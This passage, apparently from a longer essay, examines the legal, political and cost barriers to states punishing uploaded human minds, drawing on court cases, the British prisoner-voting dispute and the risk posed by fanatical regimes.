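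Scanning would make this worse if it killed the convict, because American courts generally hold that the dead have no civil rights to enforce. Benjamin Schreiber, an Iowa murderer whose heart had stopped in hospital before doctors revived him, argued that he had died and so completed his life sentence. In 2019 a state court ruled that he was either alive, and had to stay in prison, or dead, in which case his appeal was moot. That ruling was sensible for Schreiber, but an upload of an executed man would not fit either description.

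An upload serving a sentence would have a good argument against it, if it could get a lawyer. To justify the punishment, the state has to claim that the upload is the person who committed the crime, in which case the upload has a prisoner's rights. If the upload is someone else, the state is tormenting an innocent person, and if it is a program that feels nothing, the state is punishing no one. I expect a fair court would find this hard to answer, but a state could avoid the argument by not calling the simulation a punishment.

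Governments also sometimes ignore the courts. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's blanket ban on voting by prisoners was unlawful. Practical Ethics quotes the prime minister, David Cameron, as saying that prisoners "damn well shouldn't" get the vote. Britain refused to comply for years, then gave the vote only to a small number of prisoners on temporary release. Voting is minor compared with torture, but the case shows how little an international court can do for unpopular people when a popular government resists it.

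### A government that wants it

All these protections assume independent judges and officials who obey them. A fanatical government would have neither, and it wouldn't need 15% of the public to agree. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that ordinary people want to punish a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, while fanatics may think that anyone who disagrees with them deserves to suffer. Its authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and expect most believers to consider it blasphemy. They worry more about people who misread their religion and about secular regimes that punish "traitors".

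The cost would not stop such a government for long. North Korea's economy produces about $30 billion a year, and the essay estimates that the country spends a quarter of this, about $7.5 billion, on its military. At Gerda's running cost, 80 million uploads, equal to roughly one per cent of humanity, would cost $480 billion a year, far more than North Korea could pay. At $32 each, the electricity would cost $2.6 billion, about a third of its military budget. The regime would still need the computers and the scans, and its own people would be the easiest to scan.

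The subjects of a dictatorship that punished uploads would be unlikely to stop it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and North Korea's government has lasted since 1948. AI surveillance could make revolt even harder. Other countries might hesitate to invade a state with nuclear weapons, especially if many of their voters didn't believe the uploads could feel anything.

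Such a government could also punish people it can't reach. If its agents stole the scan of a dissident who had fled to Canada, a court at home could convict her in her absence and make the copy serve the sentence. Canada could protect her but couldn't help the copy, and every other exile with a scan on file would know this.
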